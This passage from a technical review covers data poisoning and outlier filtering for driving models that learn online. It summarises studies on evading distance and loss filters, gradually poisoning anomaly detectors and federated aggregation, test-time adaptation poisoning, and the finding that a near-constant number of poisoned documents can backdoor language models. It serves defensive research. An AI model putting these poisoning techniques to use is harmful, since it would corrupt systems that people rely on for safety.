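The experiments tested distance filters on images of handwritten digits and on images of dogs and fish. The filters used the true class averages, which the attacker couldn't influence. Even when the planted data equalled 30% of the clean data, no attempted attack raised the error above 4%, and the certified upper limits on the error were 7% and 10% for the two datasets. This is strong evidence that a filter can stop poisoning if the classes are well separated and the filter defines normal data using a trustworthy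 source.

The bound doesn't include the harm from removing clean data. Its clean loss is computed over all the clean examples, including those the filter would remove, so a stricter filter never makes the bound worse. Steinhardt and colleagues explicitly assume that the filter removes no important clean points. A filter that removes near-collisions violates this assumption. In their illustrated examples, the thresholds are at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter would discard about 30% of the clean examples.

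### How planted data passed the filters

The results were much worse when Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the class averages from all the data, including the planted examples. The attacker could then shift the averages, and with them the filter's limits. With up to 5% planted data, they could still certify both image sets as resilient, but with 30%, the error on the digits reached 40%. A filter in a vehicle usually has this weakness too, because it learns what is normal from data collected on the road.

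Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade filters. They tested five filters, including distance, loss and nearest-neighbour filters, each of which removed 5% of the data in each class. Existing attacks failed against these filters, but the new ones succeeded for two broad reasons. Planted examples that resemble one another can look normal as a group, and a model that has learned from planted examples may fit them well, so their losses are low.

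| Data | Filter based on | Planted data | Error without attack | Error with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | true averages | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Digits | all data, including planted | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | all data, including planted | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | true averages | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| IMDB reviews (2018 attack) | all data, including planted | 3% | 12% | 29% |
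| Enron emails (2018 attack) | all data, including planted | 3% | 3% | 24% |

Suppose a filter receives 100,000 genuine examples and 3,000 planted ones, and removes the most unusual 5%, or 5,150. If every planted example passes, the filter removes the 5,150 most unusual genuine examples. The developer loses the rare events without gaining any protection from this attack.

These experiments favor the attacker, who knows the clean data, the test data and the training method, and the models are simple linear classifiers. When Koh and colleagues changed the training method without adjusting the attack, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the other filters did not. One change was to train on each example only once, much as an online learner does. A loss filter may therefore stop a less informed attacker, but Steinhardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because determined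 attackers can often work out how a system operates.

Koh and colleagues consider anomaly detectors well suited to finding independent anomalies, such as those from natural noise. Their results are therefore a weak argument against filtering sensor faults, which don't coordinate with one another, but a much stronger one against treating data that pass the filter as safe. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes the same criticism, that these filters assume poisoned data lie far from clean data and fail when the two are close.

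### When the normal range moves

An attacker can also change which data the filter treats as normal. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that learns the usual patterns of variation in network traffic and flags departures from them. On data from Abilene, an internet backbone network, the detector normally missed 4% of attacks. When the researchers added an average of 10% more traffic along the targeted route during the week of training, it missed 24%.

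They then increased the extra traffic slowly. When it grew by 5% a week for three weeks, an attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection. A later paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, reports that gradual poisoning needs much less added traffic and only moderately more time.

In *Antidote* (2009), the same group retrained the detector each week after removing any anomalies it had found. Gradual poisoning still worked, because each week's additions fell within the range the previous week's model accepted. To counter this, the group measured the spread of the data with a method based on medians. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that poisoning had little effect on this version. Robust statistics can keep poisoned data from shifting the detector's normal range, but they don't show whether an event outside that range is real.

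Kloft and Laskov analysed a simpler online learner mathematically. It keeps a running average c of its data, accepts a new point x only if it lies within a radius r of c, and then updates the average:

new c = c + (x − c)/n

An attacker who controls all the incoming data can keep placing points at the edge of the accepted region. Each point passes the filter and moves the average by r/n, where r is the region's radius and n is the length of the learner's memory, so i points move it by i/n radii. With n at 1,000, moving the average by three radii takes 3,000 points, or five minutes at ten points a second.

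If the learner instead keeps every point in its average, starting with 1,000 clean points, each new point has less effect than the last. The same shift then takes at least 19,000 points, or about 32 minutes, but the learner also adapts slowly. A learner with a short memory adapts faster but is easier to poison. With n at 100, an attacker with full control could move the average by one radius in ten seconds.

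The danger is much smaller if the attacker controls only part of the data. Kloft and Laskov prove that if the attacker controls a share v of the data, the expected shift never exceeds v/(1 − v) radii, however long the attack lasts. This limit is 0.05 radii at 5%, 0.11 at 10% and a full radius at 50%. The proof assumes that the honest data keep the same average and that the learner continues to accept them.

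The bound protects a vehicle much less when there is little other traffic. One hostile driver among ten tracked cars might supply a tenth of the data for a motion model, but the same driver could supply all of it on an otherwise empty road.

Gradual poisoning doesn't always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested online-trained detectors on industrial control data and concluded that detectors based on physical processes "cannot easily be manipulated". To make the detector accept a large anomaly, an attacker also had to make it raise false alarms on normal data. For three attacks, adding two related sensors prevented the poisoning completely. Cars also obey physical laws, so this result may be more relevant to motion models than the results on text are. However, vehicles meet more varied conditions than an industrial plant does.

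### Robust aggregation across vehicles

In federated learning, each vehicle trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) explains that the server can't inspect the data or the training, so it can't verify that a participant is honest.

Robust aggregation limits the influence of a few bad participants. The server can take the median of the updates, average them after removing the extremes, or use Krum, which chooses the update closest to its neighbours. *Agentic Federated Learning* (2026) still lists these three among the established methods and notes that most methods follow fixed rules.

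Suppose 100 vehicles send updates to a model's estimate of how quickly a car slows for a given brake pressure. Ninety are on dry roads, and their updates are spread evenly between −0.1 and +0.1 metres per second squared. Five honest vehicles are on ice and send updates of −6, and the other five send poisoned updates.

| How the server combines updates | Hostile vehicles send +100 | Hostile vehicles send +0.05 |
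|---|---|---|
| Average | +4.7 | −0.3 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |

The median stops the crude attack, which would have made the averaged model dangerously overestimate braking, but it also removes all the information about ice. If the hostile vehicles send +0.05, a rule that excludes the most distant updates would exclude those from the five honest vehicles on ice before any hostile ones.

This example is hypothetical. Published figures on how often such rules reject honest vehicles are hard to find, but the mechanism is well known. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) explains that distance-based rules assume all participants have similar data, and calls them "not applicable" when the data differ. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* says this assumption conflicts with real use. *FedAA* (2024) treats robustness and fairness to participants as competing aims.

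The server could combine updates from icy roads separately, so that the five honest vehicles would no longer be outliers. But smaller groups are easier to take over. The guarantees in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) require fewer than half of the selected participants to be malicious. If all five hostile vehicles claimed to be on ice, they would make up half of that group.

The same limit matters when a server selects a few vehicles at random for each round. If 10% of a large fleet is hostile and the server selects ten vehicles, the chance that at least five are hostile is about 0.16%, or about once in 600 rounds. A system that trains for thousands of rounds should therefore select more vehicles per round.

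### Attacks on camera models in use

Test-time adaptation gives attackers another opportunity because a camera model updates on images nobody has checked. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) describes how poisoned images can make the model worse at classifying other people's clean images. In one test in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), 100 poisoned images reduced a model's accuracy by 22.60%. The damage also persisted after an attack with 20 poisoned images, when 100 ordinary images restored accuracy only to 64.47%.

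Entropy filters offer little protection against planted images that cause confident mistakes. They also don't protect the batch statistics that many of these models use to normalise their signals. Even if the filter leaves a poisoned image out of the parameter update, the image has already affected those statistics and therefore the predictions for the other images in the batch.

*MedBN* (2024) reports that existing poisoning defences don't apply to test-time adaptation. Many of them examine a full dataset before training, but an adapting model has only the current batch. *MedBN* also tested a defence designed for adaptation, found that it had limited effect, and proposed another that developers can add to most adaptation methods.

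### How many planted examples are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stayed nearly constant as the training set grew. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned text needed fell to about one forty-third.

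*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that for another attack, by contrast, the share of poisoned samples mattered rather than their number. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with 4,000 and 6,000. A plausible explanation, offered in a comment on the post, may be that Souly and colleagues' attack used a rare trigger phrase, which the clean data never contradicted, while the other attack tried to change the model's behaviour broadly, so every clean example worked against it.

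If this explanation is right, both results could apply to driving. An attacker who wanted to change how a model brakes in ordinary traffic would need to poison a substantial share of the data, because the false examples would compete with millions of genuine ones. Only a few examples might be needed to teach the model a false response to a strange sign, since honest drivers never encounter that sign. Memorising rare examples, which Feldman argues for, therefore creates a security risk, because a model that can learn a real event from one or two recordings can probably learn a planted one too.

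This remains an inference from language models. *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) ran a test closer to driving, poisoning a set of more than 50,000 traffic-sign images. When poisoned images were sparse, its network on average detected more of them than a clustering method did, with fewer false alarms. But the network was an offline classifier, and none of the experiments discussed here planted data on a road for a motion model that was updating as the vehicle drove. They therefore don't show how many encounters an attacker would need, or whether the change to the model would affect steering or braking.

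Attackers could also target the detectors that warn of changing conditions. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study attacks on such detectors in malware classification in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. A driving system that used a similar detector to decide when to trust large errors would have to protect that detector as well.

### Defences that don't judge an event by its rarity

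Provenance checks cover where a record came from and whether anyone has altered it. A vehicle can require a valid digital signature on radio messages, and a fleet can verify that a recording came from an approved vehicle running unmodified software. A recording of a near-collision passes these checks as easily as one of an ordinary trip. Steinhardt and colleagues' results on the digits, 4% with true averages against 40% with poisoned ones, also show the value of keeping a trusted set of data for comparison.

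A digital signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true, and a hacked vehicle may still have a valid key. Provenance checks also can't detect an event staged in front of an uncompromised vehicle's sensors. Manufacturers have to manage the keys, and records that identify the vehicle create a privacy problem.

Cross-sensor agreement tests whether independent measurements describe the same event. The system can withhold the update if a radio message reports an emergency stop but the radar shows the car moving steadily. It can accept the event, however rare, if camera, radar and message all show hard braking. The industrial experiment supports this approach. The test requires extra sensors and computing, and it loses some real events in which a sensor fails, unless the system stores disputed records for review. A staged emergency stop also passes the test, because the sensors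 all correctly record hard braking.

Rate limits help against staged events because they restrict how far the model can move even when every record is accurate. Clipping caps each update separately, so a limit on the total change over a minute or a day is also necessary. A developer can also cap each source's influence. If one tracked car can never supply more than 10% of the weight and the attacker controls no other car, Kloft and Laskov's bound suggests a maximum shift of about 0.11 radii.

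The drawback is slow adaptation. In the earlier icy-road example, a model with clipping adapted within 2.8 seconds of braking. If the model could change by only 1 metre per second squared a minute, it would need five and a half minutes. Until then, some other rule would have to make the vehicle slow down or increase its following distance.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the model if the current one turns out to be bad. This matters because clean data may not repair the damage quickly, as the attacks on camera models showed. Saved copies of a small model can take up little space. Saving the 12,480 parameters in Abuduweili and Liu's test once a minute for a day would take about 72 megabytes at four bytes per parameter.

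Deciding when to roll back is harder. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, the system loads a safe state and pauses updates if the share of honest points it rejects exceeds a limit. In a vehicle, a sudden icy patch could cause the same rise in rejections, and the system would return to its dry-road model when that model was most wrong. An attacker could also trigger rollbacks to stop the vehicle from adapting. A safer trigger would be poor performance on a trusted set of stored drives that includes icy roads and near-collisions. Rollback also erases what the system has learned from honest data since the last good version, unless it has kept the observations and can check and replay them.

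## Audits and deletion experiments: which examples filters remove

The filters described so far all rest on an assumption about the examples they reject, and researchers can test that assumption in two ways. In an audit, they compare the rejected examples with the accepted ones. In a deletion experiment, they remove chosen examples, retrain the model and measure the resulting errors. None of the studies below examined an online update in a moving vehicle, so their results apply most directly to the data a fleet keeps for offline retraining.

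### A filter that rejected kneeling workers

Gritt Robotics runs robots on solar-construction sites, where workers often kneel or bend beneath the panels. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) examines how the company's automatic labelling handles these "low poses". A detector draws a box around each person, and a second network estimates the position of each body joint and the uncertainty of that estimate. The quality filter keeps an example if the detector's confidence is at least 0.5 and the average joint uncertainty is at most 150 millimetres. The pipeline then removes near-identical poses from neighbouring video frames and sorts the rest into 14 groups by posture.

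The detector proposed about 7,000 people, and 3,762 remained at the end. Only 84 of them were in the two low-pose groups (2.23%, 95% interval 1.51% to 3.23%). The share was 0.95% in the company's own footage and 10.52% in construction images from elsewhere.

Low poses could be scarce because workers seldom kneel in the footage or because the filter rejects those poses. If workers seldom kneel, the company needs more footage, but if the filter is responsible, it would discard much of the new footage too.

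### Why the obvious audit failed

Agarwal and colleagues first assigned each rejected person to the nearest of the 14 posture groups. By this measure, low poses passed the filter at 0.32 times the rate of other poses. But the filter had rejected most of the rejected people because their joint estimates were uncertain, and the audit used the same estimates to decide who was kneeling. A standing worker with badly estimated joints could therefore count as a rejected low pose.

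To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a comparable amount of noise to poses with reliable joints and repeated the assignment. The noise alone produced a similar share of low-pose labels. The audit could therefore have given much the same result even if the filter had treated every posture alike, so they excluded the figure from their evidence. An audit of a driving filter would have the same problem if it used radar distances to count rejected emergency stops, because a false reflection can look just like an emergency stop.

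They then identified low poses in four other ways. A ratio of 1 in the table would mean that low poses passed as often as other poses.

| Check | What identifies a low pose | Pass rate relative to other poses |
|---|---|---|
| Box shape | A box that is wide for its height | 0.26 |
| Vertical span | A skeleton that is short for its overall size | 0.43–0.47 |
| Scene-based alignment | The joints, after correcting for camera tilt using the surroundings | 0.66 |
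| Image appearance | A classifier that sees only the cropped image | 0.50 |

The scene-based check was necessary because the pipeline finds the vertical direction by assuming that a line from the ankles to the pelvis points up. The assumption works for standing people but can fail badly for someone kneeling.

All four checks suggest the filter rejects low poses more often, but each has weaknesses. Two still use the estimated joints. A wide box can mean that something is hiding a standing worker's legs, although the link between box shape and rejection remained after the researchers accounted for box height, image source and contact with the edge of the image. The image classifier did well on recordings it hadn't seen, but nobody had checked it on rejected examples, which are probably harder. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for the ratios. Together, the checks are fairly good evidence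 that the filter is biased against low poses, but they don't establish the size of the bias.

The odds of a low pose before filtering equal the odds in the final dataset divided by the relative pass rate. Low poses would therefore have made up about 3.3% of the people before filtering if the relative pass rate was 0.66, and about 8.1% if it was 0.26. Both figures are rough, because removing repeated poses also changed the counts.

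The joint-uncertainty limit seems to cause most of the bias. Loosening it narrowed the gap, while changing the confidence limit had much less effect. Agarwal and colleagues tested only one pose estimator, so another might reject different people.

### Keeping a good label when another one fails

Each example has two labels with different uses, a box and a pose estimate, but the filter keeps or discards them together. If the detector draws an accurate box around a kneeling worker with a confidence of 0.9, but the uncertainty in the joint positions is 200 millimetres, the filter discards both labels. Agarwal and colleagues recommend judging them separately, so that the box can still train the person detector while the pose estimate is left out.

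This could matter even more if the image stays in the training set without the box, because, as with AMROD, the detector may learn to treat the person as background.

The box would still need its own quality check, since some boxes are misplaced or contain no person. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested whether separate checks improve the finished detector, but the principle would transfer easily to driving. If glare spoils the camera's view of an emergency stop, a developer could exclude the images and still use a valid radar track to train a motion model.

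The audit also covers only people whom the detector found. In a separate simulation, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether detectors miss people in low poses. They trained a different detector on 200 public construction images and showed it 200 artificial scenes with the same people standing or in poses from the dataset. It found 54.6% of the 968 people when they stood. Its recall, the share of people it found, was about 17 percentage points lower when they were in the dataset's poses (95% interval 14.4 to 20.3).

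A crouching person also takes up less height in the image, so the researchers resized the figures to match. They did this for 130 people who were mostly clear of one another and of the image edges.

| Comparison for the 130 people | Fall in recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original sizes | 29.2 points | 20.8 to 38.1 |
| Standing figures shrunk to match | 17.7 points | 10.2 to 25.6 |
| Posed figures enlarged to match | 24.6 points | 16.4 to 33.3 |

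Box height therefore explains only part of the problem. The simulation is also limited, because replacing one set of upright human models with another changed recall by about 17 points, as much as changing the pose did. A second detector also did worse on the posed figures across all 968 people, but its intervals for the 130 included zero.

If the company's own detector has a similar weakness, the losses multiply. If the detector finds two-thirds as many kneeling workers and the filter then passes half as many, the dataset would contain a third as many. Checking only the filter's rejects would miss the detector's losses.

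### Deleting examples that a model has memorised

An audit shows what a filter removes but not whether the model needed it. The best-known deletion experiment is by Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, who tested Feldman's theory that models need to memorise rare examples. They measured how much a model memorises an example by comparing training runs with and without it:

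memorisation = chance of labelling it correctly after training on it − chance after training without it

A score near 1 means that the rest of the data don't help the model label the example. Repeating the training for every example would take millions of runs. Instead, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For any given image, they could then compare the roughly 70% of models that had seen it with the other 30%. They used the same models to measure how much each training image improved accuracy on each test image.

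The researchers found 1,015 pairs in which the model had memorised a training image that clearly helped it classify a test image of the same class. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and for 774 of these, only one training image helped in this way. They then deleted the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained the model 100 times.

| Test images | Accuracy with all the data | Accuracy after deletion |
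|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The fall on those 888 images accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Deleting a few unusual examples therefore greatly reduced performance on similar test cases and had almost no effect on the rest. If the same is true of driving, losing the only recording of an unusual near-collision could make a model handle similar events badly while barely changing its average score.

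Two features of the experiment make the result look stronger than it would be for driving. The model was bound to do somewhat worse on the 888 images, because the researchers had selected them for their dependence on particular training images. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, and the strongest effects almost always came from these or from photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those came from images that looked alike but weren't from the same set of photographs.

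Memorised examples were only slightly more useful than average on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. About 32% of its training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number were deleted at random. The most memorised images also included mislabelled and ambiguous ones. A high score is therefore a good reason to review an example, but not enough on its own to decide whether to keep it.

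*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes training a model on a version of ImageNet with many rare classes while suppressing its ability to memorise. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Results for larger classes were mixed, and some improved. The threshold of 80 is specific to that model and dataset, but a developer would have good reason to be most careful with kinds of event that have few recordings.

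### When to keep hard examples and when to keep easy ones

Data pruning means training on a chosen part of a dataset, usually to save computing time. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked in *Beyond neural scaling laws* whether a developer should keep the examples that are hard for a model or the ones that are easy.

The study began with a mathematical model in which a fixed "teacher" labels random inputs by which side of a boundary they fall on. A briefly trained "student" estimates each input's distance from the boundary. Inputs near the boundary count as hard, and distant ones as easy. The developer keeps a chosen fraction of the inputs and trains a new student on them.

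The best examples to keep depended on how much data there was at the start. Keeping the easy examples worked better when data was scarce, but with abundant data the model could easily learn the general pattern, and keeping the hard examples worked better because they helped it learn the details. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes.

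Fleets record a lot of ordinary driving but few near-collisions, so both cases may apply to the same dataset. The results suggest keeping the difficult moments from ordinary driving, and starting with the clear examples of near-collisions, then adding ambiguous ones as the collection grows.

The theory also shows that measuring difficulty less accurately limits how much data can usefully be removed. If the student's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

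*Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that keeping only the hardest examples is optimal when data are abundant and the measure of difficulty is perfect. The best strategy keeps about 2N of the P available examples, where N is the number of parameters in the model. The error then shrinks in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P). With a hundred times as many examples as parameters, N/P is 0.01 and √(N/P) is 0.1.

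*Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) gives the opposite result for noisy data. In one case, a classifier trained on all the data became more accurate when it was retrained without the examples it had misclassified.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the labels are correct. Sorscher and colleagues' theory assumes that the teacher's labels are always right, so a hard example is never mislabeled. When labels are noisy, many of the examples the model gets wrong may be mislabeled. Whether to keep them depends, as in the million-moment example, on how many of the large errors are faults.

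Methods meant to keep hard examples may not do so in practice. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) reports that one such method mostly selected easy examples in a test on artificial data. On language tasks, its selections overlapped with those of another method for finding difficult examples about as much as random choices would. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) had earlier concluded that ranking examples by a score generally works poorly when the developer keeps 30% of the data or less.

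Pruning can also affect some classes much more than others. Every pruning measure that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet made class imbalance worse, so they had to rebalance the classes to maintain accuracy. *UNSEEN* (2025) found that under the usual approach, accuracy gaps between classes grew rapidly as pruning increased. *RCAP* (2026) warns that even keeping hard examples can eliminate classes at high pruning rates if their examples consistently have low errors, and proposes adjusting during training how many examples to keep from each class.

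*Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) points out that whether a developer notices the loss of a rare class depends on the score. Overall accuracy can hide the loss, but an average of the class accuracies counts every class equally. If pruning reduces accuracy on one of ten classes from 80% to zero, that average falls by 8 points, however rare the class is.

This is a reason for caution about one of the few pruning results from driving. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) reports removing up to 40% of nuPlan, a large driving dataset, without reducing model performance. The method removes redundant driving and tries to preserve the overall mix, which is less risky than removing outliers, but the paper describes its experiments as relatively limited in scope.

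### Keeping only examples with small losses

Small-loss selection is the common method closest to an upper threshold on prediction error. It relies on networks' tendency to learn correctly labelled examples first, which gives mislabelled examples larger losses early in training. In Co-teaching, a standard version, two networks train together, and each picks the small-loss examples from a batch to train the other.

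*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on medical images. The table shows accuracy at the end of training on a set of tissue images with nine classes of similar size. In the "confusable" case, the researchers used a model's predictions to choose plausible wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
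| 20%, random | 84.0% | 89.6% |
| 50%, random | 52.3% | 82.8% |
| 50%, confusable | 56.5% | 86.5% |
| 90%, random | 10.2% | 8.8% |

Selection clearly helped when up to half the labels were wrong, but with random errors, stopping training earlier worked at least as well. At 50% random errors, ordinary training reached 93.0% when the researchers chose the stopping point using a validation set that also had wrong labels, compared with 87.7% for Co-teaching. With confusable errors, Co-teaching kept a large advantage, 89.6% to 76.3%.

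On a set of skin images with seven classes of unequal size, however, small-loss selection discarded every correctly labelled example of two classes, and accuracy on both was zero. Ma and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class, but these thresholds have the same limitation as AMROD's for groups without a class of their own.

*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) measures how many correctly labeled examples small-loss selection loses in a test on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. With one fixed threshold, 62% of the examples selected after ten passes through the data had correct labels, hardly better than the 60% in the full set. After 60 passes, 79% did, but the share of all correctly labeled examples that the method kept had fallen from 41% to 18%.

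Both this paper and *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) recommend tracking how the model responds to an example throughout training. If the example is labeled correctly, the model's confidence in that label usually rises faster than its confidence in any other. This usually doesn't happen with a wrong label, even if both examples start with the same loss. Tracking could help separate difficult events from bad labels when a fleet's model is retrained offline, but it is of little use to an online learner that receives each observation once and must decide immediately whether to use it.

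### How clipping affects small groups

Clipping keeps every example, but it can still make rare ones harder to learn. Most of the evidence comes from research on differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. The usual method for training with differential privacy clips each example's gradient and then adds random noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested the two steps separately on handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged.

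| Training method | Accuracy on the digit 8 |
|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Both | 77% |

Capping gradients and adding noise together reduced accuracy on the digit 2, which was still common, only from 99% to 98%. At the start of training without either step, the average gradient for the digit 8 had a length of 12, while those for common digits were below 3. A cap of 1 would cut a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its length, but one of length 3 only to a third. A batch of 256 images contained just two or three 8s, so their weakened gradients had little chance of outweighing the noise. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the model couldn't learn it.

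For driving, the 4-point loss from clipping alone is more relevant than the 20-point loss from both steps, because clipping for outlier protection doesn't add noise. Clipping seems to cause some loss but preserve far more than exclusion, which would have left the model with no 8s to learn from. This is one small experiment, though, and the loss could be larger for events much rarer than 500 in 55,000.

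Later studies have found less consistent effects. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, compared private and ordinary training on six datasets. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six but widened the accuracy gap between groups on only four. Choosing training settings specifically for the private model narrowed the gap on three datasets and removed the effect of privacy on only one. They also found that a method could widen the gap on one performance measure but not on another. They always used clipping and noise together, so their results don't isolate the effect of clipping.

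Theoretical work supports the gradient explanation. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) shows that classes or groups with larger gradients lose more to clipping, and finds that examples with unusual features are the most likely to be misclassified. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines long-tailed examples by how atypical they are as well as by the size of their class. By that definition, a pedestrian lying in the road belongs to the long tail even though pedestrians are common.

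One remedy is to stop the cap from becoming too small. Some methods adjust the cap to the observed gradients, which tend to shrink as the model learns ordinary examples. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) adds a lower limit to preserve updates from minority groups. A driving model with an adaptive cap could use a similar limit, but each faulty reading could then move the model further.

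### Hard examples that a model couldn't learn

Removing hard examples sometimes helps even when their labels are right. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people label next. Most such methods choose examples the model is uncertain about, the reverse of EATA's rule.

Karamcheti and colleagues tested eight active-learning methods on answering questions about photographs, using five models and four datasets. None consistently did better than choosing examples at random. To find out why, they tracked the model's confidence in the correct answer throughout training. In VQA-2, a dataset of about 400,000 questions, confidence stayed low for 25% to 30% of the examples, so the model wasn't learning them.

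Labelling errors were too rare here to explain so many hard examples, though earlier work had attributed such examples to them. The researchers checked 100 hard examples from each of two datasets, and all of them belonged to a few recognisable kinds. Some questions required the model to read text in the image or to know something the image didn't show. Others were too vague to have one answer or needed several steps of reasoning.

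Karamcheti and colleagues then ranked the examples by learnability and removed the lowest-ranked. After they removed half of the pool, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing 25% or 10% helped less.

This is strong evidence that much of a learner's training can be wasted on examples it can't learn. Driving models can have the same problem. A motion model that receives only the positions of nearby cars can't learn to predict braking for a red light, however many examples it is trained on. Skipping those examples might help that model, but the recordings would still be valuable for training one that receives camera images.

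Karamcheti and colleagues removed examples only to diagnose the problem, and they say that models will need better ways to learn when such examples are present. The questions they removed, about text and general knowledge, were legitimate ones that a user might ask. For a fleet, it is sensible to leave such recordings out of the current update and quarantine them for a later model.

### How to audit a filter

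Experiments on hard examples give conflicting results because some hard examples are rare and useful, some have wrong labels, and others are too difficult for the model to learn. A developer therefore has to check what a particular filter rejects. Agarwal and colleagues recommend checking the labels on samples of both kept and rejected examples, and stating which population each figure describes, such as all recorded images or only the detected people.

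An audit has to sample both accepted and rejected examples, because you can't calculate what share of a given kind of event the filter accepts from the rejected ones alone. This is difficult when the events are rare. Suppose a filter rejects 1,000 of a million moments, and reviewers find 50 near-collisions among the rejects. They then check 3,000 accepted moments at random and find none. With 95% confidence, near-collisions could still make up as much as 0.1% of the accepted moments, or about 1,000. The filter could therefore have accepted anywhere from none to 95% of the near-collisions.

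A better method is to search all million moments for likely events with a signal that the filter doesn't use. If the filter rejects data based on errors in the predicted position of the car ahead, the search could look for hard braking in the vehicle's own accelerometer data. Reviewers would then watch the video of each candidate without knowing whether the filter had accepted it. This search would miss near-collisions in which the driver swerved or didn't react, so the audit would need other searches for those.

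The independent labels also need testing. The developer can add the kind of noise found in rejected examples to accepted ones and label them again, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the joints. If the labels change, errors in the data could be causing the apparent bias.

The results might look like this hypothetical table:

| Event type | Events found | Passed the filter | Pass rate | 95% interval |
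|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision | 80 | 40 | 50% | 39% to 61% |
| Flooded road | 10 | 5 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| Sensor fault | 200 | 10 | 5% | 3% to 9% |

The near-collisions and flooded roads have the same pass rate, but the evidence on flooded roads is much weaker. These intervals assume that the events are independent. A two-second event sampled ten times a second contains 20 moments, and counting each moment separately would make the intervals far too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole recordings when they estimate how common low poses are.

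Because the labels don't depend on the filter, the developer can reuse them to test other thresholds. If a looser threshold raised the pass rate from 50% to 80% for near-collisions and from 5% to 7% for sensor faults, it would admit 24 more near-collisions and 4 more faults from the table.

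## Driving experiments that train on failures and takeovers

Some researchers deliberately train on the kinds of moments an outlier filter might exclude. They let a trained driving model drive until it fails or is about to fail, work out what it should have done, and retrain it on those moments. TakeVLA, RoG-DAgger and RefineDrive, all published in 2026, raised driving scores this way. All three retrain offline and rely on a simulator to judge what happened, so they provide stronger evidence that learning from failures is useful than that a vehicle can distinguish those failures from faults.

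These methods address a weakness of imitation learning. A model that learns by copying good drivers gets very few examples of the moments before a crash, because good drivers seldom come close to crashing. When the model drives by itself, small errors add up and take it into situations its training didn't cover. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in SimLingo, a widely used research model that drives from a front camera. SimLingo's training data contained few moments within two seconds of a collision, but its own driving in simulation often produced them. Of the 68 failures analysed, 53 involved collisions.

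Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, is a 2011 method for closing this gap. The model drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and the developer adds these examples to the training data and retrains the model. In driving, researchers usually collect the data around takeovers.

### TakeVLA: learning from the second before a takeover

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TakeVLA and applies it to SimLingo, which writes a short statement of what it is about to do before it outputs a path and speeds. SimLingo drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, while a rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, runs alongside it. The expert reads the position of every road user directly from the simulator, so it doesn't depend on a camera.

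The expert takes over for 2.5 seconds if SimLingo has failed for half a second to slow down behind another car, if a collision is less than a second away at constant speed, or if SimLingo is stuck in dense traffic after missing a chance to change lanes. The expert's driving during those 2.5 seconds serves as the correct answer.

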